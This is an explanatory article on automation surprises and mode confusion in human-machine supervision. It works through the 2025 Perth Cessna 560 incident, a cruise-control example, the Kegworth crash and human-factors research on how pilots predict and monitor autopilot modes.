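# How Unpredictable Automation and Surprised Operators Cause Accidents

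## What an automation surprise is

An automation surprise happens when someone supervising an automated system notices it doing something unexpected, or failing to do something expected. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, came to the subject mainly through aviation, because airline pilots spend much of a flight monitoring computers that steer the plane. Surprises also happen in hospitals, factories and cars. Most are harmless, but some end in accidents because people act before they understand what the system is doing, and the system then responds to their actions.

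An automation surprise starts with a supervisor's prediction of what the system will do next. The supervisor cannot follow every step of the system's workings, so they base the prediction on a mental model, which is their understanding of how the system behaves. If the system's state changes and the supervisor misses the change, the prediction is wrong, and so is any action based on it.

### A night approach to Perth

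On the night of 13 August 2025, a Cessna 560, a small twin-engined jet, was carrying a patient and two medical staff to Perth, Western Australia. In *Descent below minimum sector altitude, ground proximity alert and unstable approach* (2026), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), the national accident investigator, reconstructed the flight from a cockpit camera and the flight data recorder. The first officer was flying, at this stage by giving instructions to the autopilot, while the captain monitored. The first officer had more than 9,000 flight hours but only about 50 in this type of aircraft. The captain had 470 hours in the type and trained other pilots on it.

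Air traffic control cleared the crew to descend to 3,000 feet and then follow the instrument landing system, a pair of radio beams that guide an aircraft to the runway. The localiser beam marks the runway's centreline, and the glideslope beam marks a descent path of about three degrees. An aircraft usually levels off below the glideslope and flies on until it meets the beam. The approach therefore depended on levelling off at 3,000 feet, which was also the lowest altitude that guaranteed clearance from the terrain in that sector.

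The first officer set the altitude selector to 3,000 feet and armed the approach mode, and the system captured the localiser at once. As the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the captain suggested setting "the minima", the height at which a crew must either see the runway or abandon the landing. The first officer agreed. The minima was 260 feet, but the selector moves in steps of 100 feet, so the captain set 300 at 20:45:25. The operator's procedures did not include this step for this kind of approach, but they included a similar one for the simpler approaches that the crew had mostly been flying in the preceding weeks. The ATSB thinks the crew may have done it out of habit.

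Thirteen seconds later the aircraft descended through 3,000 feet. The first officer asked why it had not levelled off or captured the glideslope. The captain could see that they were below the glideslope and that the system was in pitch hold, a mode in which the autopilot keeps the nose at the angle it had when the mode began. But neither pilot knew why they were still descending. The ATSB could not determine why pitch hold had come on.

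At 20:46:15 the captain told the first officer to select vertical speed mode to slow the descent. The button was hard to find in the dark because the light behind the one next to it had failed, which made the row look wrong. During the search the autopilot disconnected, with a tone and a light that lasted one second. The ATSB concludes that the first officer had probably pressed the disconnect switch on the control yoke or moved the electric trim, though neither pilot remembered disengaging the autopilot. While both pilots were looking for the button, the aircraft rolled left and its nose dropped. It had lost 300 feet in the 33 seconds after passing 3,000 feet, and it lost another 740 feet in the next 21 seconds.

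At about 1,000 feet above the ground, the terrain warning sounded, but neither pilot recalled hearing it. Five seconds later the captain switched the autopilot back on and announced it. The first officer, who was having trouble with a headset, did not recall hearing that either and kept trying to fly by hand. At 650 feet the warning changed to "pull up". The autopilot disconnected again, probably because of the first officer's steady force on the yoke. At about 500 feet the captain took control and climbed. While turning back towards the approach, the captain banked the aircraft to 50 degrees, twice the operator's limit. They landed about five minutes later, after a final approach that was faster than the operator's rules allowed.

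### Modes, and losing track of them

The pilots were exercising supervisory control, in which a person sets targets and watches while a computer does the moment-to-moment steering. On the Cessna, the autopilot moves the aircraft's controls. It normally follows a flight director, a computer that works out the pitch and bank needed to stay on a chosen path. A flight management system holds the route and can supply that path. The pilots use a row of seven buttons to choose what the flight director should do, and the altitude selector to set where a climb or descent should stop. A mode display on each pilot's main screen lists active modes in green and armed modes, which become active when their conditions are met, in white.

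A mode is a state of a system in which a given input or event produces a particular set of behaviours. For example, once an aircraft has captured the glideslope, a pilot can turn the altitude selector and the aircraft will continue down the glideslope. Under the operator's procedures, crews do this so that the right altitude is already set if they have to abandon the landing. If a pilot makes the same turn a little earlier, while the aircraft is still descending towards its assigned altitude, it changes the altitude at which the aircraft will level off.

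Mode confusion is a mismatch between the mode the operator believes is active and the actual one, even if it has had no consequences. A mode error is an action that would be right in the believed mode but is wrong in the actual one. Both seem to have occurred in the last half-minute of the descent at Perth. After the captain re-engaged the autopilot, the first officer apparently still believed the aircraft was in manual flight, which is mode confusion. The steady force on the yoke was a mode error, because that is how a pilot flies by hand, but with the autopilot on, it works against the autopilot and eventually disconnects it. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of *Behind Human Error*, points out that a mode error requires both a user who has lost track of the device's configuration and a device that responds differently to the same input in different configurations.

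The early turn of the altitude selector is harder to classify. It was a mode error if the captain believed the aircraft had already captured the glideslope, but the ATSB does not report what the captain believed, and habit would explain the action just as well.

The surprise came when the first officer asked why they were still descending. Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, complained that everybody used the phrase "automation surprise" even though it was ill-defined. The phrase is more useful if it refers only to the moment when an operator notices that the automation isn't doing what they expected. Under this definition, mode confusion can last for miles without any surprise, and an operator who has made no error can still be surprised. The moment of noticing tends to come late. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour"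 Accidents*, found that crews generally discover the mismatch when the aircraft does something odd, such as flying through its target altitude without levelling off, rather than from their displays. By then the crew has lost some of the time it had to recover.

Researchers disagree about whose understanding is at issue. Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, divides the literature into two camps. One measures an individual's thinking against a norm, and the other treats making sense of events as work spread across people and equipment. The Perth case offers some support for the second approach, because the pilot who knew that the autopilot was back on was not the one holding the yoke.

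### A cruise control with five modes

The same trouble can arise in a far simpler machine. Degani was driving on a highway on a rainy night, in traffic moving at about 40 miles per hour, and set the cruise control to that speed. When the rain stopped and the traffic sped up, he pressed the gas pedal and drove at 60 for about ten miles. By the time he reached his exit he had forgotten about the cruise control, and the car had no light or display to remind him. He lifted his foot, planning to coast down the ramp and take the bend at its end slowly. When the car slowed to just below 40, the cruise control cut in. He lost control of the car as it sped into an intersection, which was luckily empty.

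Andre and Degani describe five modes of this system, ranging from fully manual to fully automatic. The table shows what each control does in each mode. A dash marks a combination they do not discuss.

| Mode | On/off switch | Set-speed button | Pressing the gas pedal | Releasing the gas pedal | Brake | Resume button |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Goes to On | No effect | Car speeds up | Car slows | Car slows | No effect |
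| On (no speed stored) | Goes to Off | Stores the current speed; goes to Active | Car speeds up | Car slows | Car slows | – |
| Stored (driver has braked) | Goes to Off | – | Car speeds up | Car slows | Car slows | Goes to Active at the stored speed |
| Override (driver's foot on the gas) | Goes to Off | – | Car speeds up | Car slows to the stored speed, then goes to Active | Goes to Stored | – |
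| Active (cruise control holds the speed) | Goes to Off | – | Goes to Override | Foot already off | Goes to Stored | – |

The column for releasing the gas pedal shows the important difference. In On, the car keeps slowing, but in Override it slows only until it reaches the stored speed, when the cruise control takes over. This takeover is the only transition in the system that happens without the driver doing something at that moment, so it is a small example of an indirect mode change, one that a system makes without a direct command.

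Andre and Degani then say that a driver needs three things to predict the next behaviour: an accurate model of the modes and transitions, the ability to sense the events that trigger transitions, and some way of keeping track of the current mode. They add that the display should keep track of the mode so that the driver does not have to remember it. But without relying on memory, even a driver with a perfect model of the system cannot predict which of the two outcomes will follow, because the switches sit in the same positions in On and in Override.

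The driver was a researcher on mode errors who had pressed the button himself, yet he forgot about it within ten miles. A driver with a good memory would have been fine, but a design that is safe only for people who remember better than he did requires a lot of its users.

### Reliable systems can still surprise

The cruise control worked exactly as its makers specified, but the driver could not predict what it would do. Reliability is how often a system works as specified, while predictability is how well a given operator can say in advance what the system will do. Engineers can make a system more reliable without making it more predictable.

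The Perth incident shows how easily pilots can confuse a system's proper response with a failure. ATSB's earlier summary of the case, *Descent below minimum safe altitude and ground proximity alert involving Cessna 560*, records that the crew reported the autopilot disengaging and recalled an "autopilot fail" message. The final report traces both disconnections to likely inputs by the first officer, and the only equipment fault on the aircraft that it lists among the contributing factors is the lighting of the buttons. The descent past 3,000 feet also looks like correct operation, because according to ATSB's description of the selector, the flight director continues the descent if a crew selects a lower altitude before the aircraft has levelled off. Pilots who do not remember making an input have no easy way to tell the system's proper response to it from a failure.

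Woods and Sarter heard designers respond to evidence of such breakdowns by saying that the system had "performed as designed". That is often true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a system can follow its specification and still do something the crew couldn't foresee. Predictability depends on who is predicting, and the descent that baffled two experienced pilots would presumably have been obvious to the engineer who wrote the selector's logic.

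Automation can also be unreliable but highly predictable, and the same incident includes an example. In late 2023 Airservices Australia, which runs the country's air traffic control, changed the settings of an alarm that warns controllers about low aircraft. The alarm then went off for almost every arrival on runway 24, so controllers learned to expect a false alarm, and they were nearly always right. Airservices fixed the problem in June 2025, but the controller handling the Cessna two months later did not know about the fix and still expected false alarms. When the alarm went off, the controller judged that the aircraft was above the safe altitude, although the screen showed it at 2,100 feet, and silenced the sound. The warning to the crew went out 35 seconds after the alarm.

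### When surprises are most likely

Woods and Sarter concluded that surprise is most likely when a system acts without an immediately preceding command from its user, the user's mental model of how it works in different situations has gaps, and feedback about what the system is doing and will do next is weak. Weak feedback is one source of what the literature calls opacity, the degree to which the person in charge cannot see a system's state, reasons and next actions. Woods and Sarter drew the three conditions from simulator studies, pilot surveys and incident reports, mostly about the airliners of the 1980s and 1990s. The conditions are an informed judgement about a pattern, not a formula.

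The two cases above suggest that a surprise does not need all three conditions in full strength. Degani's car had received no command for the previous ten miles and gave no feedback, but even a perfect model of the system would not have helped the driver. At Perth, the gap in the crew's model seems to have been the main cause of the surprise. The system acted on a setting that the captain had made thirteen seconds before, but the crew did not connect that setting with the system's behaviour. The pilots' screens showed both the selected altitude and the active mode, and the captain read the mode correctly once there was a reason to look.

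### Where the idea came from

Concern about automation surprises predates the term. In *Flight-Deck Automation*, Wiener and Curry (1980) wrote that engineers should now ask whether to automate a cockpit function, not whether they could. They suspected that cockpit automation might already have passed the best point. Automating a task, they argued, turns the person who used to do it into a monitor. They also guessed that moderately reliable equipment might be the most dangerous, since it works well enough that people trust it but fails too often to justify that trust. One of their cases resembles the later one at Perth. In December 1972, the crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 near Miami became absorbed in refitting the bulb of a landing-gear light that had failed to come on. Nobody noticed that the autopilot had disengaged, and the aircraft descended in a slow spiral into the ground.

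Three years later, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why monitoring is a bad job to give a person. She observed that designers who regard operators as unreliable try to remove them, but still leave them whatever the designers could not work out how to automate. The result is an arbitrary collection of tasks that includes taking over when something goes wrong. But skills fade without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring may now be a beginner. Operators also need time to build up knowledge of the plant's current state. Manual operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get the feel of the process, whereas someone who must step in suddenly has only minimal information. Experiments on vigilance had also found that even motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about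 half an hour on a source where very little happens.

Bainbridge described a computer that is installed because it makes better decisions than a person. A person is then supposed to check those decisions, though the computer makes them faster than anyone can follow and uses more information than anyone can weigh. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. The argument was about process plants such as chemical works, but it has been taken up widely. Strauch (2017), in a tribute also titled *Ironies of Automation*, found about 1,800 scholarly works that had cited Bainbridge's paper by late 2016.

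In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989, published in a Royal Society journal the following year), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman argued that poor feedback causes the problems that critics blamed on the amount of automation. In 1985 an engine on a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot compensated, with little to alert the crew, until it reached its limit, and the aircraft then rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the pilots recovered it. Norman asked the reader to imagine that the captain had handed control to a first officer instead. The first officer would almost certainly have mentioned having to correct more and more, and the crew would have looked for the cause. Norman thought the automation of the time was at an awkward middle level. It could take over from people in normal conditions, but it couldn't cope with every abnormal one or keep up the running commentary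 that a crew provides without thinking.

To show that automation was not essential to the problem, Norman added a case without any. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod while its captain sat incapacitated at the controls. The first officer noticed nothing unusual in the silence because this captain hardly ever answered anyway. The case shows that a silent person can be as hard to read as a silent machine, but it is weaker evidence that automation is not to blame, since by Norman's own account people usually talk and autopilots do not. Norman also conceded that the information was technically available in the 747, because the autopilot physically turns the control wheel and any of the crew could have looked at it. Nothing drew their attention to the wheel, and Norman admitted that nobody yet knew how to do this well, since simply adding alarms had already made things worse.

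Nadine Sarter and David Woods brought these ideas together by studying pilots who worked with the new cockpit computers. Sarter and Woods (1993) collected several of their studies for NASA, including a paper titled "How in the world did I ever get into that mode?" Pilots they met asked similar questions, such as "What is it doing now?" Earlier writers had mostly worried that people would fail to notice broken equipment. Sarter and Woods studied working equipment that changed mode, sometimes by itself, while the crew thought it was still in the previous mode.

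### From surprise to accident

The events at Perth follow a sequence that recurs in other cases: prediction, unnoticed change, surprise, correction, counter-reaction. The crew expected the aircraft to level off at 3,000 feet and did not notice that the new altitude setting had cancelled the level-off. They were surprised when the aircraft went through 3,000 feet. They responded by looking for a button, and during the search the first officer probably disconnected the autopilot. The aircraft reacted by rolling and descending more than three times as fast. The captain re-engaged the autopilot to correct this, but the first officer was still pulling on the yoke, and the autopilot disconnected again. Woods and Sarter use the term "going sour" accident for cases in which people and automation together turn a small, recoverable event into a serious one.

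Bainbridge had explained why each of the last two steps can make the other worse. An operator who takes over without recent practice tends to overshoot and then has to correct it. Each time the process responds, the operator has to work out whether the response shows a fault in the system or only a misjudged correction, while the process keeps changing.

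## How operators predict what an automated system will do

The Perth crew expected the aircraft to level off. Operators make predictions like this all the time, usually without noticing.

Suppose an airliner is cruising toward its top-of-descent point, where the flight management system has calculated that it should start down. The autopilot is in vertical navigation, a mode that follows the stored flight path up and down. The pilot's mental model, built from training and experience, includes the fact that in this mode the aircraft begins its descent by itself, provided somebody has set the altitude selector to a lower altitude. The pilot sees that vertical navigation is on, the selector is at 10,000 feet and the point is five miles ahead. From the model and these readings, the pilot predicts that in less than a minute the thrust will come back and the nose will drop, and so checks the vertical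 speed as the aircraft crosses the point.

Mumaw, a Boeing researcher, diagrammed a similar process in *What's it doing now?* (2000), a talk to a London symposium. In the diagram, pilots build a mental model of the automation from training, experience and stories, then use it to work out the automation's current state and anticipate the next one. Mumaw argued that good monitoring is "knowledge-driven", and *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness* (Mumaw, Billman and Feary, 2020) later described monitoring as sense-making rather than scanning. If that is right, a gap in the mental model harms both prediction and monitoring. A pilot who doesn't know that the altitude selector can block a descent will wrongly expect the aircraft to start down, and will also have no reason to check the selector.

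An operator's prediction can fail because their model of the system is wrong or because the data fed into that model are wrong. *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, a project description from Decision Research, a research institute in Oregon, lists the same two main causes of automation surprise. Sarter and Woods found both when they asked Boeing 737 pilots to describe times when the flight management system had surprised them. In nine reports, the aircraft reached the top-of-descent point and kept flying level. Some pilots' models were wrong because they had not realised that the altitude selector overrides the target stored in the computer.

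Another crew left the wrong cruise altitude in the computer after air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. When they reached the displayed point, everything was switched on but the aircraft did not start down. By the time they worked out why, they had passed the point and slowed from 280 knots to 190. They then started the descent, and the computer took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the planned path. This set off an alert at air traffic control and pushed the aircraft to its maximum speed.

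Operators sometimes see the reading they expect instead of the one in front of them. *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* (Mumaw and Billman, 2023) gives the example of Spanair flight 5022, whose crew visually checked the flaps before take-off but failed to see that the setting was wrong. The paper compares this with a well-known experiment in which almost half of the people following one part of the action in a video missed a "gorilla" walking through the scene.

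### How a rule loses a condition

Pilots would find it hard to learn a complete model even if they tried. In *Explaining Sarter & Woods' Classical Results* (1998), the psychologist Denis Javaux set out to write down every rule by which four of the 737's autopilot modes switch on, arm or switch off. He found the airline's operations manual incomplete, incoherent in places and sometimes wrong. He needed the maintenance training manual, interviews with instructors and a maintenance engineer, and several simulator sessions to fill the gaps. The four modes had 44 rules, and Javaux estimated that the whole autopilot had more than one or two hundred.

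Pilots learn much of how the automation works by using it. Mumaw complained that courses for new pilots of automated aircraft taught how to operate the system but little about why it behaves as it does or when to use each mode. The airlines expected pilots to learn the rest on the job, where they get poor feedback and have no teacher.

Most rules have several conditions. According to Javaux, if one of them is almost always true when a pilot uses the rule, the pilot never needs to think about it and comes to remember the rule without it. Javaux called this frequential simplification.

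One of the 737's rules can serve as a worked example. When the aircraft nears its selected altitude, the autopilot enters altitude capture, a mode that eases it into level flight. It leaves this mode for vertical speed mode, which holds a chosen rate of climb or descent, when three conditions are all true:

1. Altitude capture is active.
2. The pilot changes the selected altitude.
3. The change is greater than 100 feet.

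Controllers usually assign altitudes in steps of 1,000 feet, so a pilot who changes the altitude will nearly always satisfy condition 3. A pilot who learned the rule by using the system would probably remember it as "if I change the altitude during capture, I get vertical speed mode". The table compares the two versions of the rule.

| Capture active? | Altitude changed? | Change over 100 feet? | Actual rule | Remembered rule |
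|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Vertical speed | Vertical speed |
| Yes | Yes | No | No switch | Vertical speed |
| Yes | No | – | No switch | No switch |
| No | Yes or no | – | No switch | No switch |

Three yes-or-no conditions can combine in eight ways, and the two versions disagree in only one of them. If the change is too small one time in a hundred, the pilot's version will be right the other 99 times. The pilot has no reason to doubt it, although a computer that compared the two versions would find the difference at once. Javaux does not report pilots making this particular mistake, and the one-in-a-hundred rate is only an illustration.

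The shorter rule also takes less effort. Javaux measured the complexity of a rule by the average number of conditions a person must check to know whether it applies. For the three-condition rule, the average is 1.75 if each condition is as likely to be true as false, because half the time one check is enough, a quarter of the time it takes two, and otherwise it takes all three. Under the same assumption, a two-condition rule needs 1.5 checks. In practice the saving is larger. When the conditions are nearly always true, a careful pilot has to check almost all of them every time, so dropping one saves nearly a whole check.

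Javaux's example is the altitude hold button, which tells the autopilot to stay at the present altitude. The button works unless the aircraft has captured the glideslope. Pilots press it on every flight but hardly ever on the glideslope, so they remember that pressing it holds the altitude. Javaux describes pilots on the glideslope pushing the button repeatedly without success. One crew in Sarter and Woods's survey had captured both beams when air traffic control suddenly asked them to hold their altitude and turn 90 degrees left. They tried altitude hold and then the button for selecting a heading, but neither would engage. Eventually they switched off all the automatic flight systems.

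People also apply rules from one mode to similar modes, which Javaux called inferential simplification. This is usually sensible, because one rule can cover several modes. For example, a pilot who pulls or pushes hard enough on the control column will override any of the four modes that Javaux analysed. But a borrowed rule can fail when a mode looks like the others and behaves differently. In several climbing modes, the autopilot captures the selected altitude when the aircraft gets close to it. In go-around mode, which pilots use to abandon a landing and climb away, it does this only if the selected altitude is more than 1,000 feet above the aircraft when the mode starts and the adjustable tailplane is in a position that suits a single autopilot. Otherwise, the aircraft climbs through the selected altitude.

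Both kinds of simplification push pilots towards the same error here. Most airports set a high enough go-around altitude that the extra conditions are nearly always true, so pilots tend to forget them. The rule they remember is then identical to the rule for the other climbing modes. Go-arounds are also rare, so pilots have only a weak memory of the real rule to set against the one borrowed from those modes.

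The evidence for this account is suggestive but thin. Javaux estimated how often conditions were true by interviewing instructors, some of whom seldom flew ordinary flights, and called the results preliminary. Most of the errors the account explains were already known, so its fit with them is weak support. Stronger support comes from several difficulties that it predicted before anyone had reported them, and that instructors at the Belgian airline Sabena then confirmed. It is also hard to tell whether a pilot has forgotten a condition or never learned it, and the second is quite likely given how unsatisfactory Javaux found the manual. The distinction may not matter much for the accident sequence, since the pilot's prediction is wrong either way. *A method for predicting errors when interacting with finite state systems* (Javaux, 2002) extended the idea beyond cockpits to machines that move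 between a fixed set of states.

### What pilots knew about their own system

Sarter and Woods collected most of the errors that Javaux tried to explain. They first sent a survey to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline. The 135 who replied averaged 944 hours in the aircraft. Earl Wiener's earlier survey had found that about 55% of Boeing 757 pilots with more than a year on the type were still being surprised by the automation, and about 20% said they did not understand some modes and features. Sarter and Woods got similar ratings, but they also asked the pilots for descriptions.

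Pilots had trouble entering data in 54 reports, often because the airline was running three slightly different versions of the software. Another 38 reports concerned the way vertical navigation calculates and follows its path, which many pilots could not picture. In 28 reports the system had changed mode without a command, most often when the autopilot left vertical speed mode because the climb or descent was too steep to keep a safe airspeed. Only about 15% of the pilots replied, and those with a striking incident to report were presumably more likely to do so. The counts are therefore a better guide to the kinds of surprise that occur than to how often they occur.

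Sarter and Woods next watched ten crews learning to fly the 737-300. The pilots quickly learned recipes for standard tasks, but many could not use what they knew in a new situation, a problem psychologists call inert knowledge. For example, a pilot might correctly describe what the autothrottle, which moves the thrust levers, does during take-off but be unable to say what it would do if the crew abandoned the take-off.

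Sarter and Woods recruited 20 airline pilots for the simulator study. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 on ordinary flights, and six were about to finish their training on it. Each pilot flew a one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco on a training simulator, with an instructor acting as the other pilot and as air traffic control. Sarter and Woods designed the flight around the problems from the survey. Some tasks required the pilot to act, and others were questions about what the system would do next, which the pilots mostly answered during quiet parts of the flight.

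Fewer than six of the 20 had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. The group did much worse on questions about how the system behaves.

| Task or question | Pilots who failed |
|---|---|
| Abandon a take-off at 40 knots, including switching off the autothrottle | 16 of 20 |
| Predict both autothrottle mode labels that appear during the take-off run | 15 of 20 |
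| Give the height below which go-around mode becomes available | 15 of 20 |
| Name all three ways to leave approach mode after capturing both beams | 17 of 20 |
| Say how the system controls speed when vertical navigation follows a calculated descent path | 11 of 20 |
| Say how it controls speed when vertical navigation descends at a target speed instead | 12 of 20 |
| Say what happens if the climb is too steep in vertical speed mode | 11 of 20 |
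| Explain the effect of losing the glideslope signal at about 3,000 feet | 46% |
| Explain the effect of losing it below 1,500 feet | 85% |

The abandoned take-off would probably matter most in practice. Above 64 knots, a pilot can pull the thrust levers back. Below that speed, the autothrottle is still moving the levers towards take-off thrust, so they will move forward again as soon as the pilot lets go. Sixteen pilots described the procedure without mentioning the autothrottle. When the experimenters asked whether they would disconnect it, three realised they had left it out, and two said they might hold the levers back by hand. Of the four who got it right, one thought disconnecting was just standard procedure and didn't know why it was needed.

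Javaux points out that simulator training concentrates on take-offs abandoned at high speed, because those are the dangerous ones. If so, frequential simplification would explain the result, because the speed in training is always above 64 knots and pilots have no reason to remember that it has to be.

The figure for approach mode makes the pilots seem less capable than they were, since a pilot needs to know only one way to leave the mode. But seven pilots could not name any. Another seven named at least one method that works and at least one that does not. Six pilots thought that pressing the approach button again would switch the mode off, and five thought that choosing another vertical mode would. Pilots normally leave a vertical mode by choosing another, so those five seem to have applied the usual rule to approach mode.

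A pilot who answers a question about the automation wrongly might still act correctly in flight. One who felt the thrust levers creep forward, for example, might well work out what to do. Some pilots said they would hold the levers back, but this did not reassure Sarter and Woods, because a pilot who does not understand what the autothrottle is doing is unlikely to foresee the need. The glideslope failure also gave them some direct evidence that pilots can be slow to recognise a problem. Several indications disappeared from the main attitude display, which the pilots were looking at, and some took minutes to realise that anything was wrong.

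Experience made a large difference on only three tasks. One was the question about climbing too steeply, which all six trainees and five of the 14 experienced pilots got wrong. Another was programming a temporary descent to avoid traffic, which five trainees failed to do but every experienced pilot managed. On the rest, pilots seem to have learned little from hundreds of hours of flying. Sarter and Woods suggest this is because pilots can work around the parts of the automation they do not understand, so they have less and less incentive to learn them.

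A larger study had similar results. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain incidents in which properly working automation had done something unexpected. They could use 178 of the questionnaires. For the easiest incident, in which the aircraft turned too late to join the localiser beam and overshot it, 83% of pilots gave only acceptable explanations. About half did so for an aircraft that did not respond to a command to turn just after take-off, and for one that climbed past a newly selected altitude. This fell to 29% for an aircraft that did not join the approach to a new runway, and to 21% for a vertical navigation descent that missed its altitude restrictions.

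Mauro and colleagues noticed that the easiest case resembles manual flying, where a pilot who approaches the beam too fast and at too sharp an angle will also overshoot it. In the hardest cases, the computer makes calculations the pilot cannot see. The captains had an average of 10,854 flight hours and the first officers 2,418, yet flight experience did not predict how well pilots did. This conflicts less with Sarter and Woods's results than it seems to, because their trainees had never flown the aircraft outside training. Perhaps pilots learn the common conditions in their first months on a system and little about the rare ones after that.

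Few of the pilots seem to have suspected a gap. Only 4.6% said that they knew a small or very small amount about automation.

### What pilots looked at

These studies mostly tested the model. To find out about the data, researchers had to know where pilots were looking. Mumaw, Sarter, Christopher Wickens and colleagues from Boeing, NASA and the University of Illinois tracked the eyes of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots, ten captains and ten first officers, during a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles.

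As Mumaw described the design, the experimenters changed the runway before take-off, had air traffic control send the aircraft off its stored route, and altered the cruise altitude. Each change forced the pilot to reset some of the automation. The experimenters also put false labels on the mode display, twice for the vertical mode and once for the autothrottle, to see whether the pilots would notice. After the flight, they tested each pilot's understanding of the modes.

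The pilots looked at basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, far more than at indications of what the automation was doing. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected had come on, and they often missed changes the system made by itself. Some pilots looked at the mode display but didn't think through what it meant for the aircraft.

One event separates these failures quite well. During the cruise, the experimenters put the aircraft into VNAV ALT, a vertical navigation mode that holds the present altitude and will not start the descent. The pilot needed to change it to VNAV PTH, which follows the stored path, before the top-of-descent point. Mumaw and Billman report that only four of the 20 pilots made sure of the right mode in time. Nine of the others looked directly at the mode label and did nothing, so they either did not take it in or did not know what it implied.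 The other seven apparently never looked at the label, so they lacked the data. Many of the pilots whose aircraft flew past the top-of-descent point were surprised and could not explain why it had happened.

Mumaw and Billman use the result to warn airlines against judging a pilot's awareness by eye movements alone. People's minds can wander while they look at a display, and pilots can notice some changes without looking straight at them. A correct action is better evidence that the pilot saw and understood the label, though it is still worth asking the pilot.

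On the other hand, the study may overstate how often omissions go uncaught, because it tested only one person at a time, with a second pilot who was working for the experimenters. An airliner has two pilots who are supposed to catch each other's omissions. It is unclear how much this helps. In *Concurrent pilot instrument monitoring in the automated multi-crew airline cockpit*, Jarvis (2017) raised the possibility that some accidents blamed on inadequate monitoring really came from parallel monitoring by the two pilots. Two pilots who share a model would expect the same things and so tend to look in the same places.

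### A coincidence at Kegworth

Operators may not notice that their model of a system is wrong, because a model with a missing condition usually predicts correctly. Sometimes a coincidence also seems to confirm a wrong model when an error is most dangerous. Besnard, Greathead and Baxter (2004) studied such a coincidence in the crash of a British Midland Boeing 737-400 near Kegworth, England.

On 8 January 1989 the aircraft was climbing on its way from London to Belfast when a fan blade broke in the left engine. The aircraft shook, and the cockpit smelled of burning. The pilots decided the trouble was in the right engine. They disconnected the autothrottle and throttled the right engine back, and the shaking died down almost at once. They then shut it down and headed for East Midlands Airport on the damaged left engine. That engine ran well enough at the low power they needed for the descent,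 but it failed when they called for more thrust on the final approach. The aircraft hit a motorway embankment just short of the runway, and 47 of the 126 people on board died.

The shaking had actually stopped because the pilots disconnected the autothrottle, which had been demanding more power from the left engine than the engine could steadily give. The engine then settled at a slightly lower speed. Besnard and colleagues argue that when one event follows another as an operator expects, the operator can mistake the first for the cause of the second and become more confident in a false model. They describe such events as a random co-occurrence. "Random" is a little strong for Kegworth, since the crew probably did calm the left engine, though not in the way they thought.

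Some invented numbers show how reasonable the mistake could have seemed. Suppose the pilots were 60% sure that the right engine was at fault. They thought that throttling it back would stop the shaking with a probability of 0.9 if they were right, and only 0.1 if the fault was in the left engine. After the shaking stopped, they should have been 93% sure:

0.6 × 0.9 ÷ (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.93

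Suppose they had known what disconnecting the autothrottle could do to a damaged left engine, and so had put the second probability at 0.7. The same event would have raised their confidence to only 66%, surely too low for shutting down an engine. They needed a better model of the autothrottle to see that the evidence was weak.

The pilots had better evidence available afterwards, because the vibration gauge for the left engine kept reading high for several minutes. But they believed they had solved the problem. Expectations guide where people look, so the pilots had little reason to study the gauge of an engine they thought was healthy.

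### A measure of surprise

Information theory, the mathematics of communication, offers a way to put a number on how unexpected an event is. If an operator gives an event the probability P before it happens, then

surprise = −log₂ P(event)

Surprise is measured in bits. An event that the operator gives a 50% chance carries one bit of surprise, and each halving of the probability adds another bit. An event given a 90% chance carries 0.15 bits, and one given a 1% chance carries 6.6 bits.

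The probability in the formula is the operator's own estimate, so the same machine behaviour can surprise one operator much more than another. In the earlier example, the autopilot leaves vertical speed mode when the climb is too steep. A pilot who knows this rule and sees the speed falling might give the change a probability of 0.9, while a trainee who has never heard of the rule might give it 0.01. The trainee's surprise, measured in bits, is then more than forty times the pilot's. Predictability therefore depends on both the system and the operator. Mauro and colleagues found tentative evidence for this in their questionnaires, where pilots who rated the flight management system as more predictable also explained its behaviour better. This is only a correlation, but it is what one would expect if a better model of the machine makes it easier to predict.

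A low average surprise can hide a gap in an operator's understanding. Suppose a pilot has forgotten that altitude hold does not work on the glideslope, and is 99.9% sure on each press that the button will work, but it fails once in a hundred presses. The 99 successes carry almost no surprise and the one failure carries about ten bits, so the average is about 0.1 bits per press, a tenth of the surprise in a coin toss. By this measure the pilot understands the button very well, even though the failure always comes on an approach, when the aircraft is close to the ground and the pilot has little time to work out what has happened.

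The measure also does not depend on whether the operator is correct. With the invented numbers for Kegworth, the pilots would have given the shaking a 58% chance of stopping when they throttled back the right engine. When it did stop, the event carried about 0.8 bits, less than a coin toss.

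## How systems change state without the operator noticing

A pilot can understand the autopilot, read its display correctly and still be wrong a few seconds later because the system has changed mode. Airliners offer many opportunities for this error because they have so many modes. A report by Boeing researchers, quoted in AeroSafety World (2008), put the number of thrust, lateral and vertical modes on a typical transport aircraft at about 25.

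*Analysis of Complexity Evolution Management and Human Performance Issues in Commercial Aircraft* (Vakil and Hansman, 2000) traces the growth of these systems from the Boeing 727 of 1964 to the 777 of 1995. Manufacturers built them up in increments, which seems to have left no consistent representation of the whole, so there may be no overall logic for a pilot to learn.

Vakil and Hansman scored mode transitions by cyclomatic complexity, a measure from computer science that counts the independent paths through a piece of logic. A transition that depends on one yes-or-no condition scores 2, and adding a second condition with "and" raises the score to 3. In a survey of 93 pilots, the transitions they identified as complex had high scores. The measure doesn't include how often pilots encounter a transition, which probably matters too if Javaux is right that pilots forget conditions that are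 nearly always true.

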